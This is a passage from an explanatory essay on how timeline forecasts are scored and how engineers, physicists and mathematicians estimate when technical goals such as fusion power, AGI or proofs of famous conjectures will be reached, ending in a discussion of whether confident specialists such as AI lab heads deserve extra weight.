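# Engineers, physicists and mathematicians on how far off a technology is, and whether expert confidence predicts accuracy

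## What a timeline forecast says and how it is scored

A timeline forecast is a statement of when people will reach some technical goal, such as a power station that runs on fusion or a machine that can do most human work. Governments, investors and research managers ask for such forecasts, often from people trained in engineering, physics or mathematics. Suppose an engineer puts a goal ten years off, a physicist puts the same goal twenty years off, and a mathematician doubts that anyone now alive will see it. (These answers are invented and could be assigned to the three in any order.) All three know the subject and sound sure, and a listener with money to commit has to decide whom to believe. The listener might suppose that each profession tends to give earlier or later dates than the others, or that the most confident of the three is the most likely to be right. Both ideas can be tested,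 but a test needs more information than people usually give when they say how far off something is.

### What a bare date leaves out

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. He recalled the remark in a 1908 speech quoted in the blog post *Overconfident Pessimism*. The remark can be scored in two ways, because it's unclear how much confidence he meant to express. If he meant it literally, he ruled out flight before 1951 and was wrong. If he meant only that there was an even chance of flight by 1951, then a flight in 1903 was surprising but consistent with his forecast.

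A forecaster can remove some of the doubt by giving a median date, the date by which she thinks success is as likely as not. Even this leaves a lot open. The arithmetic of risk that builds up over time appears in work by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, on political forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. If an event has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

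1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance each year amounts to a 63.4% chance over a century. (Some people mistakenly add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%.) The same calculation can be reversed to find the yearly chance implied by a median forecast. For someone who gives a median of fifty years and assumes a constant yearly chance, with no particular schedule in mind, that chance is about 1.4%. This implies a 13% chance of success within ten years and a 25% chance that the goal is still out of reach after a hundred. The middle 80% of this person's probability runs from about year 8 to year 166. Someone with a construction plan might also say "fifty years" but mean 45 to 55.

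The goal needs a definition too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment, and both from its effects on society. Language models largely drafted this report for the research organization RAND, and its human authors checked it. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The wording of a question can matter as much as its substance. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the surveys' term for machines that match or beat humans at most or all work. Their median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later, though many listeners would take the two goals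 for one. Definitions don't explain all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely.

Forecasting researchers check a question's wording with the clairvoyance test, which says that someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. Tetlock and colleagues asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. They acknowledged that someone might still dispute what counts as a declared nuclear power.

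### Scoring a range

Suppose forecaster A gives a median of 10 years and an 80% range of 8 to 12 years. This leaves a 10% chance that engineers succeed before year 8 and a 10% chance that they succeed after year 12 or never. Forecaster B gives a median of 20 years and an 80% range of 5 to 60 years. Engineers reach the goal in year 15.

A's median is five years too early and B's is five years too late, so the two are equally far off. Only B's range contains the actual date, but this is weak evidence against A. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. If A is calibrated, A's 80% ranges will miss one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. A second miss in a row would be stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster misses twice running only 4% of the time. Five misses in five would have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and would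 be strong evidence that A is not calibrated. These calculations assume that the goals are unrelated. If all five depended on the same cheap battery, the forecasts could easily fail together.

The hit rate is the share of a forecaster's stated ranges that contain the true value. (Some researchers use the term for how often the outcome that a forecaster thought most likely came about.) For 80% ranges it should be close to 80% over a long run, and a much higher figure is also a fault. B's success in year 15 shows little skill, because a range of 55 years is hard to miss. If B made twenty unrelated forecasts of this kind and all twenty ranges contained the true value, it would be a sign that B's ranges were too wide for what B knew, since this would happen to a calibrated forecaster only about 1% of the time.

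More commonly, people give ranges that are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than their stated confidence implies. This is called overprecision. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, describes it as putting too much probability close to a favoured answer. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained facts such as the length of the Nile, and fewer than half of the ranges held the right figure. There is separate evidence on whether working professionals do better.

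### Scoring a probability

For a yes/no question, such as whether anyone will reach the goal within twelve years, the usual measure is the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(p − outcome)²

averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squares over "rain" and "no rain" alike, so his version runs from 0 to 2; the yes/no version is half of that.

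He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they thought. Squaring does this. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on what she states, and it is zero only when p equals q. If she thinks 60% and says 90% to impress a client, she adds 0.09 to her expected score. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

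A's and B's ranges already imply answers to this kind of question. A gives a 10% chance of success within 8 years and 90% within 12. B gives 10% within 5 years and 50% within 20, and a straight line between those points puts B at 18% for year 8 and 29% for year 12. This example assumes that A would have said 99% for year 20.

| Success within | Outcome | A states | A's score | B states | B's score |
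|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | no | 10% | 0.01 | 18% | 0.03 |
| 12 years | no | 90% | 0.81 | 29% | 0.08 |
| 20 years | yes | 99% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | | 0.12 |

A beats B on two of the three questions, but one confident error gives A the worse average, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a person would score by answering 50% every time. But all three answers depend on a single event, so the table amounts to one result, and judging A fairly would take more trials.

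Over many trials, a good score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days, who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

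The average Brier score splits accordingly:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, with forecasts grouped by stated probability and each group weighted by its size. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Resolution measures discrimination and is the average squared gap between the groups' shares and b. The forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 + 0.25 − 0, or 0.25. A colleague who says 80% on half of the days and 20% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, scores 0 + 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the colleague's forecasts distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

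### Three meanings of confidence

People call a forecaster confident for different reasons, and sometimes they mean the date. Someone "confident about fusion" expects it early, while a confident sceptic expects it late or never. Confidence in this sense describes the forecaster's median date, which can be early even when the forecaster is very uncertain. For example, a person may give a median of ten years and an 80% range of 2 to 80 years.

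Confidence can also mean a narrow range, as with A's 8 to 12 years. Hit rates show directly whether such ranges are too narrow. This kind of confidence is independent of optimism. Moore and Healy imagine a hundred students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20 of them scored above 5. These students are both pessimistic and overprecise. A forecaster who is 99% sure that some machine is more than fifty years away is also both, if such machines arrive sooner in one case out of ten.

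Confidence can also mean a firm manner of speaking. A could offer 8 to 12 years hesitantly, and B could offer 5 to 60 firmly. A listener at a meeting probably notices the manner first, but it is the hardest of the three to score, because a tone of voice has no stated probability to compare with a frequency. A forecast's wording can also leave the probability unclear. In the long-range forecasting exercises that Muehlhauser (2019) examined for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, forecasters often gave no degree of confidence, and otherwise tended to write "possibly" or "likely", which readers can take to mean very different probabilities.

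The claim that confident experts are more often right might mean that early dates have been more accurate than late ones, that experts who give narrow ranges are accurate enough to justify them, or that people who speak firmly forecast more accurately than people who hesitate. These meanings need to be separated before the claim is tested, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

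### Why distant dates are hard to score

Muehlhauser, who was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, but concluded that he could learn little from the old forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. With the growth of the internet, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer qualifies. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the researchers who checked it had to guess because their two sources disagreed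 and one counted only from age 15.

Forecasters can also look good because the questions are easy. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. The same can happen with rare events. Tetlock and colleagues scored 42 questions on whether a country or group would become a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and five ended in yes. A person who answered 0% to all of them, knowing nothing about the countries, would have had a Brier score of 0.12, less than half the 0.25 from a constant 50% forecast. Someone who says "not within ten years" about every hard technology can score well in much the same way. A good score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a simple rule like that one.

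Few long-range forecasts have reached their target dates. Tetlock began collecting expert predictions in the 1980s, some of them for 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser notes that when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their dates. Tetlock and colleagues could not finish scoring the 25-year questions until 2022, and one question from 1997, about nuclear war within a century, stays open until 2097. For human-level AI, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

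A single success can refute a claim of "not within fifty years" at any time, but nobody can confirm it until the fifty years have passed. Of such claims made in 2000, the only ones settled by 2026 are therefore wrong, however many of the rest turn out to be right. Claims that a goal will be reached within fifty years have the opposite bias, because the only ones settled early are right. Giving probabilities for several dates reduces the problem a little. B gave a 10% chance of success by year 5, so in year 5 a scorer can compare that figure and B's five-year figures for other goals with what happened, without waiting for year 60.

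## How engineers, physicists and mathematicians estimate the distance to a goal

Engineers have a reputation for estimating the distance to a technical goal by listing the jobs that remain, physicists by tracking a number that has to rise, say, a thousandfold, and mathematicians by asking whether the goal needs an idea that nobody has had. There is little evidence on how often they actually reason in these ways when asked for a date, so it's safer to treat these as types of reasoning, which one person may combine. There are also exceptions to the reputations. The engineer Theodore Wright is known for extrapolating a trend, and the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein ran a long project from a list of steps.

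### Dividing the work into parts

An engineer can estimate when a new machine will be ready by dividing it into parts, estimating how long each will take, and adding up the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order. She then adds a margin. The argument for this method is that even an unprecedented machine consists mostly of parts similar to ones people have built before. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station, but firms have built large magnets, pumps, steam turbines and concrete halls, and they know roughly how long these took.

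Research on expert judgement gives the method some support. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises the conditions under which earlier studies found that experts do well, including divisible problems, repeated tasks and feedback on mistakes. A bridge builder has all of these, while someone building the first machine of its kind can divide the problem but gets less repetition and slower feedback.

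The margin need not be a guess. In the late 1950s planners on the US Navy's Polaris missile programme developed a method called PERT, which uses three figures for each task: the shortest plausible time a, the most likely time m and the longest plausible time b. They took the expected time to be

(a + 4m + b) / 6

A task that will most likely take 6 months, but might take as few as 4 or as many as 26, has an expected time of 9 months, which is 50% longer than the most likely time. Most tasks can run late by more than they can finish early, so a plan that adds up the most likely times will tend to be too short, even if each of those times is right.

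In *Technology path dependence and evaluating expertise*, an online dialogue, the technology blogger bhauth describes a similar way of estimating costs. To price a heat exchanger made from an unusual alloy, bhauth starts with the price of an ordinary one and looks at how much more existing types cost when their material is harder to work. Raw materials set a lower limit, since a product made of carbon fibre must cost at least as much as the fibre. Bhauth then compares the results, rechecks them if they differ, and allows for companies choosing a worse design than expected. Estimating a date would require further assumptions about money and staff. Such an estimate is hard for an outsider to check because, by bhauth's account, even a passing remark about the cost of heat exchangers depends on "a whole pyramid of assumptions".

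Engineers can also grade how finished a part is using NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (researchers have observed only the basic principle) to 9 (the complete system has worked on a real mission). Level 3 is a proof of concept in the laboratory, and level 6 is a prototype that works in realistic conditions. A planner can grade every part of a design to find the least mature one, which often determines when the whole design will be ready. But the levels rank maturity and don't measure the time left. Going from 6 to 7 may take longer than going from 1 to 4, so the planner still has to find out how long earlier technologies took to go through the same levels.

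For goals that concern price, engineers have a more exact tool. Wright, who worked on aircraft, reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general form is now called Wright's law: cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output. If the first unit costs C₁, the cost of unit number x is

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

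and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20% fall, b is about 0.32.

Suppose the cost of a battery has to fall to a quarter of its present level, and it drops by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. That takes about 6.2 doublings, or roughly 74 times the present cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the goal is about 12 years away, and if it doubles every four years, about 25. The date depends on how many batteries people buy, which governments and investors can influence. Wright's law cannot be applied to a product that nobody can make yet, because the curve has to start from a first unit.

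When the engineer's method fails, it is usually because a task is missing from the list. A margin based on past delays to known tasks may be too small to cover tasks nobody thought of. One commenter under *Overconfident Pessimism* gives the example of the flying car. People described the problem as designing a small aircraft that could also use a road, and inventors solved it. But they still had no transport system for flying cars, which would have required work on safety, automation and public policy.

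People also misjudge the tasks they do list. Armstrong and Sotala, drawing on work by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, write that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. So the engineer who knows a design best may need somebody else to check the schedule.

### Following one quantity

A physicist may begin by asking whether natural law permits the goal at all. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual-motion machine however much money its inventor raises, and this is a firmer forecast than any schedule. Another commenter under *Overconfident Pessimism* is almost as sure that practical travel near the speed of light is not coming soon, because physicists understand the size of the problem and know that every practical form of propulsion falls far short. Most goals that people argue about pass this test. The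 physicist then looks for the quantity that governs success, works out the value it has to reach, and extrapolates from its past values. If the quantity doubles every d years, the time remaining is

d × log₂(required value ÷ present value)

Fusion shows the strength of this approach. A reactor that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, keeps itself hot if the reactions heat the fuel at least as fast as heat escapes. Let n be the density of the fuel, T its temperature and τ the confinement time, which measures how long the fuel holds its heat. In the useful range of temperatures, the heating is roughly proportional to n²T². The heat stored in the fuel is proportional to nT, so it escapes at a rate proportional to nT/τ. Heating therefore keeps up with the losses when

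n²T² ≥ constant × nT/τ

which simplifies to

nTτ ≥ constant

Physicists call nTτ the triple product. For this fuel it has to reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at around 150 million degrees. (The keV, or kiloelectronvolt, is the unit fusion physicists use for temperature.) Because this one number summarizes many design choices, physicists can use it to compare a machine that holds thin fuel for seconds with one that crushes a pellet for less than a billionth of a second. They also know the target before anyone has built a machine that reaches it.

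Neural scaling laws, which many people use to forecast progress in AI, involve similar reasoning with less theory behind it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and colleagues reported a regular pattern in the loss of language models, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Several of his co-authors, including Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, had also trained as physicists. They found that loss falls as a power of the computing power used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05:

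loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much. If developers quadrupled the computing power they used each year and the pattern held, halving the loss would take ten years.

In fusion, theory provides the target, but the rate of progress towards it is known only from past machines. Language models improve along a regular trend, but no theory gives the loss at which a model could do a physicist's job. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of trend a non-causal model, because a forecaster can extend it without understanding what drives it. They give Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a very successful example. They suggest testing such a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. To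 them, Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

Trends can stop. The triple product of the best magnetic fusion machines stopped rising for about two decades after the 1990s. A forecaster may also have picked a quantity that was not the obstacle, or not the only one. A fusion power station needs a plasma that passes the fusion threshold, but it also needs a supply of tritium and walls that withstand years of neutrons. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against aeroplanes on physical grounds, and the Wright brothers soon refuted him. Armstrong and Sotala found the same weakness in many forecasts of human-level AI. The forecasters chose a level of computing power, often one comparable to the brain's, and predicted AI for the year in which computers would reach it. Many gave no reason to think that only computing power was missing.

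### Asking which idea is missing

A mathematician's goal can be clearer than any engineer's. Trefethen (2026), in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, describes mathematics as the only discipline in which people can pose a problem and unambiguously solve it a century later. One of his examples is Fermat's last theorem, which dates from 1637 and wasn't proved until 1994. But mathematicians can know exactly what they want to prove without knowing how close they are to proving it. An attempted proof with one faulty step may be a week from completion or worthless, and often nobody can tell which until someone repairs the step or gives up.

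Mathematicians therefore ask which idea is missing. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand this, yet Physics World uses it as an example of a problem that mathematicians could solve only by inventing new tools. Andrew Wiles developed many of them for his proof, and a planner in 1900 could not have listed them as tasks. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, seems to be a similar case. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao of UCLA told an interviewer in March 2026 that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

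A person who cannot describe the missing idea has little basis for estimating how long it will take to find, which is a good reason not to give a date. Armstrong and Sotala write that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they recognise how hard insight is to predict. This is a general observation, and Armstrong and Sotala did not count mathematicians' forecasts.

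According to a well-known story, the mathematician David Hilbert once ranked three problems by how far off their solutions were. This was about twenty years after his 1900 lecture *Mathematical Problems*, which he opened by wondering what new methods the coming centuries would disclose. The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who arrived in Göttingen as a student in 1919 and heard Hilbert lecture on number theory. Constance Reid tells it in her biography of Hilbert, which Cosgrave quotes in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*.

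Hilbert told a lecture audience that there had been much recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and that he hoped to live to see a proof. He said Fermat's last theorem apparently needed entirely new methods, but the youngest people in the room might live to see it solved. He said nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, which means that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

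Mathematicians solved the three problems in the opposite order. Aleksandr Gelfond proved a closely related result in 1929, and Rodion Kuzmin published a proof for 2^√2 the following year, while Hilbert was still alive. Fermat's last theorem remained unproved until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted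 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This anecdote depends on one listener's memory, and a random ranking of three problems would come out exactly backwards one time in six, so it can't show that mathematicians are bad at judging how far off a solution is. It does show how misleading recent progress can be, because the problem on which Hilbert saw the most progress was still open a century later, and the one he thought hopeless was solved in about ten years.

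His remark about 2^√2 may be an example of the typical mistake of treating one's own lack of ideas as evidence that a goal is far off. *Overconfident Pessimism* suggests that Wilbur Wright made this mistake when he put flight fifty years off, because he was close to the difficulties and saw no way past them. Ignorance is a reason to widen a range towards both earlier and later dates. Mathematicians had little warning in 2026 either. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that, not long before the November proof, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

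A long search without success is still some evidence that the goal is far off. Suppose a mathematician thinks the yearly chance of finding an idea is either 4% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. If twenty years pass without the idea, she should put about 65% on the lower figure, and her estimate of the chance in the next year falls from 2.5% to about 2%. Twenty years of failure by a whole field changes her estimate only modestly, so her own failure to think of anything this month should change it far less.

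Progress on easier related problems may be a better guide. A commenter under *Overconfident Pessimism* argued that a problem is probably far off if much simpler related problems also look far off. The commenter's example was the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker conjecture, seemed just as hard to approach. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. The full proof followed 45 days later, so the easier result gave little warning.

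### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala call these two kinds of remaining work grind and insight. Grind follows known steps and needs mainly effort, money and time, while insight depends on an idea nobody has yet. Grind can be creative. Video games take a lot of design and testing, but studios have made enough of them that their release dates, though often too optimistic, are seldom absurd. They suggest that Moore's law could be the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly steady rate of growth. Forecasts of insight need much wider ranges than forecasts of grind.

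Armstrong and Sotala would accept a grind forecast only if the forecaster makes a good case that only grind remains, with no new insights needed. They thought forecasts based on scanning and simulating a human brain were among the few AI forecasts that did this. They also point out that it is harder to predict when a missing insight in AI will arrive than when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved, because mathematicians know the exact statement they have to prove, whereas nobody knows what the missing insights for AI would be.

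Physicists who work on quantum computers make a similar distinction between research and engineering. IEEE Spectrum reported on a public discussion in which Matthias Troyer of Microsoft said the science had advanced far enough to show a path to a useful machine in five to ten years. John Martinis, then at Google, was less willing to give a date because the work still involved scientific research as well as engineering. Troyer agreed that basic science makes it hard to predict a great invention for the following year. They seem to have disagreed about how firmly anyone could date the remaining research.

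The classification of the finite simple groups is a large example of grind in mathematics. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Sixty years ago nobody had a complete list of them. Walter Feit and John Thompson had opened the way by proving a conjecture of William Burnside's. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) dates the conjecture to 1902 and the proof to 1962. In 1972 Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme for completing the list. A commenter under *Overconfident Pessimism* says people expected a classification because Gorenstein had a specific blueprint, and offers this as a counterexample to the idea that nobody can see a major result coming.

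Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, eleven years after he set out the programme. But the proof for one family, the quasithin groups, had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the repair, which took more than 1,200 pages, in 2004. As with many engineering schedules, a task that people had counted as finished turned out to need years more work.

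People can also estimate how long an insight will take without knowing what the idea is, by taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found usable dates for 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The waiting times roughly fitted a constant 1% chance of a solution each year, which would leave half of all conjectures open after 69 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, also used conjectures from Wikipedia, with updates to 2020, and found a half-life of 117 years, or about 0.6% a year. Hisano, Sornette and Bergal all warn that such lists favour famous problems and probably leave out many that people solved quickly. Hisano and Sornette add that the number of mathematicians has grown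 so much that their data do not support a firm conclusion.

They still offered a best guess for P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024. An earlier magazine estimate, based on only 18 solved problems, had been about 50%. The problem was still open in August 2026, when Trefethen wrote about it, but one outcome is weak evidence against a 41% forecast.

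The arithmetic is a bigger concern. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution reaches 41% after 53 years, the time from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. If Hisano and Sornette reached their figure this way, they counted 41 years that had already passed without a proof. When the yearly chance is constant, those years don't make a later proof more likely. For a problem still open in 2012, 1% a year gives a chance of only about 11% by 2024, or slightly more if the number of mathematicians keeps growing.

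A rate estimated from past centuries may also no longer apply. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys papers that made substantive use of AI in mathematics and lists 717 named open problems in them, with 103 still open and 93 partly resolved. A language model assigned these labels from the authors' own descriptions, so the labels don't independently verify the results. Authors are also more likely to write up a success than a failure, so the figures can't give a new yearly rate, but they do suggest that the old one is a poor guide to 2026.

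AI may also be changing which problems require insight. Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had already toyed with but had not managed to put together. If the missing idea was partly a combination of known ones, a machine that can try many combinations may be able to solve by grind some problems that once needed insight. Keating's first impression was that the November proof of the full hypothesis was quite different.

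### One goal worked three ways

Suppose three forecasters consider the same goal and agree on what would count as success. The engineer sees 20 known tasks that must be done one after another. Each should take half a year, for a total of 10 years. Similar projects have overrun by 50%, so she gives a median date 15 years away.

The physicist sees one quantity that has to grow a thousandfold. It has been doubling every 18 months, and a thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, so he also arrives at about 15 years. The estimates happen to agree because of the numbers in the example.

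The mathematician thinks one idea is missing and that there is a 2% chance each year that somebody will find it. The chance that it is still missing after T years is 0.98^T, which falls to 50% at her median of about 35 years. Her 80% range runs from about 5 years to about 115. Although her median is 20 years later than the others', she gives a 26% chance of success within 15 years.

| Work that remains | Median | A change that adds about five years |
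|---|---|---|
| 20 known tasks, with a 50% overrun | 15 years | 7 more tasks |
| A thousandfold gap, with a doubling every 18 months | about 15 years | a gap of ten thousand instead of a thousand |
| One missing idea, with a 2% chance each year | about 35 years | a 1.75% chance each year instead of 2% |

The table shows how sensitive each estimate is to error. If the physicist is wrong about the gap by a factor of ten, his estimate is off by only five years, though it could be off by any number of years if the trend stops. The mathematician's median also moves five years if she changes her yearly chance by a quarter of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unknown idea that precisely.

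The engineer's range depends on whether delays tend to occur together. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each taking 9 months on average with a standard deviation of 4.5 months. If the delays are unrelated, many cancel out, and her 80% range is only about 13 to 17 years. But one cause, such as a shortage of money or skilled staff, can delay every task. If the overall overrun could be anything from nothing to 100%, the total runs from 10 to 20 years. An engineer who treats related delays as unrelated will give ranges that are too narrow, even if she is right about each task.

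A mathematician's estimate depends heavily on how many ideas are missing and whether one is enough. Suppose there are three possible ideas, each with a 2% chance of being found in any given year. If any one of them would do, the median wait is about 11 years. If the goal needs all three, and people look for them at the same time, the median is about 78 years.

The three forecasters could agree on every fact about the tasks, the trend and the yearly chance, and still give different dates because they disagree about what remains. A single forecaster may also be unsure what remains. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that only the engineer's 15 years of work remain, and a 50% chance that someone must find the missing idea before that work can start. If she takes the 15 years as fixed, her median is 15 years, but there is also a 10% chance that the goal is more than 95 years away. If she lowers the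 first probability to 40%, her median rises to 24 years.

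## Whether a specialist's confidence should count: the arguments

A listener who can't tell whether a goal still needs a new idea may decide to trust whoever is closest to the work. The case for giving extra weight to a confident specialist has four premises:

1. Specialists know things that outsiders don't, including results nobody has published.
2. They know which obstacles are serious, and they can judge the parts of the problem.
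3. This knowledge helps them give better dates.
4. The more of it a specialist has, the more confident she will be.

If all four are true, a confident specialist is more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

The heads of AI laboratories are a convenient test. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a program that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was more confident than ever that powerful systems were two or three years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years off. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system that can build its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.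 Clark is confident in the sense that he predicts an early date, but he isn't nearly certain of it, since he leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer.

Laboratories see results first because they test models before releasing them, but their lead may last only months. Altman wrote a few weeks after OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason through problems, so outsiders could already see some of what may have impressed him. A lead of a few months helps more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2035.

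Specialists also know some obstacles better than others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to wait for failures in real use and learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects. Training models gives someone no special knowledge of these obstacles. In an essay on whether AI progress was slowing, which Willison (2024) recommended, Narayanan and two colleagues saw little reason to trust company insiders for their expertise, since they thought universities had just as much. A reader asked what that claim was based on.

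The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a researcher may know exactly which pieces are missing and still be bad at estimating how long they will take. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, one random group estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and another estimated when labour would be fully automated. The two groups presumably knew much the same facts about AI, yet their median dates were 69 years apart.

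In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) found that people's confidence matches their knowledge only loosely. They asked people for ranges that were 98% sure to contain the distance between two cities. People knew less about the distance from New Delhi to Peking than from London to Tel Aviv, and they gave wider ranges for it, but not wide enough. The true distance fell outside 28% of the ranges for New Delhi to Peking and 15% of those for London to Tel Aviv.

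Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to predict students' class standing from their first-year grades. People made about the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but they were much more confident with the single B, even though one grade is less information than two. The researchers suspected that the public would likewise trust a unanimous panel of three experts more than a panel of twelve in which ten agreed. If so, three laboratory heads who agree will sound more convincing than they should.

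### What a commercial interest does to the evidence

Laboratory heads need investors, and investors like early dates. This doesn't make the dates wrong, but it makes them less informative. Suppose a listener thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far. A disinterested specialist would call it near 80% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it were far, so hearing her say "near" raises the listener's probability from 50% to 80%. A chief executive raising money might say "near" 95% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Hearing him say it raises the listener's probability only to 54%. (These percentages are invented.)

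A specialist's financial interest can also change direction. *AI hype machine*, by jsr6720, quotes a passage from the essay on slowing progress in which Narayanan and his colleagues discuss Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run a start-up with much less capital than its rivals. They suggest he may have begun to talk about running out of training data because investors had to believe that a smaller company could compete. They offer this as a guess, and he may simply have changed his mind.

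One commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* wouldn't treat forecasts about cars by the heads of car companies as serious evidence, because they're likely to be biased. The commenter would rather ask workers and technicians, especially off the record, but expects some bias from them too.

### Overconfident pessimism

Muehlhauser noticed confidence in the other direction. In *Overconfident Pessimism* he describes talking to leading scientists, mostly in computer science. They would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, and then say at once that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. His objection comes to this:

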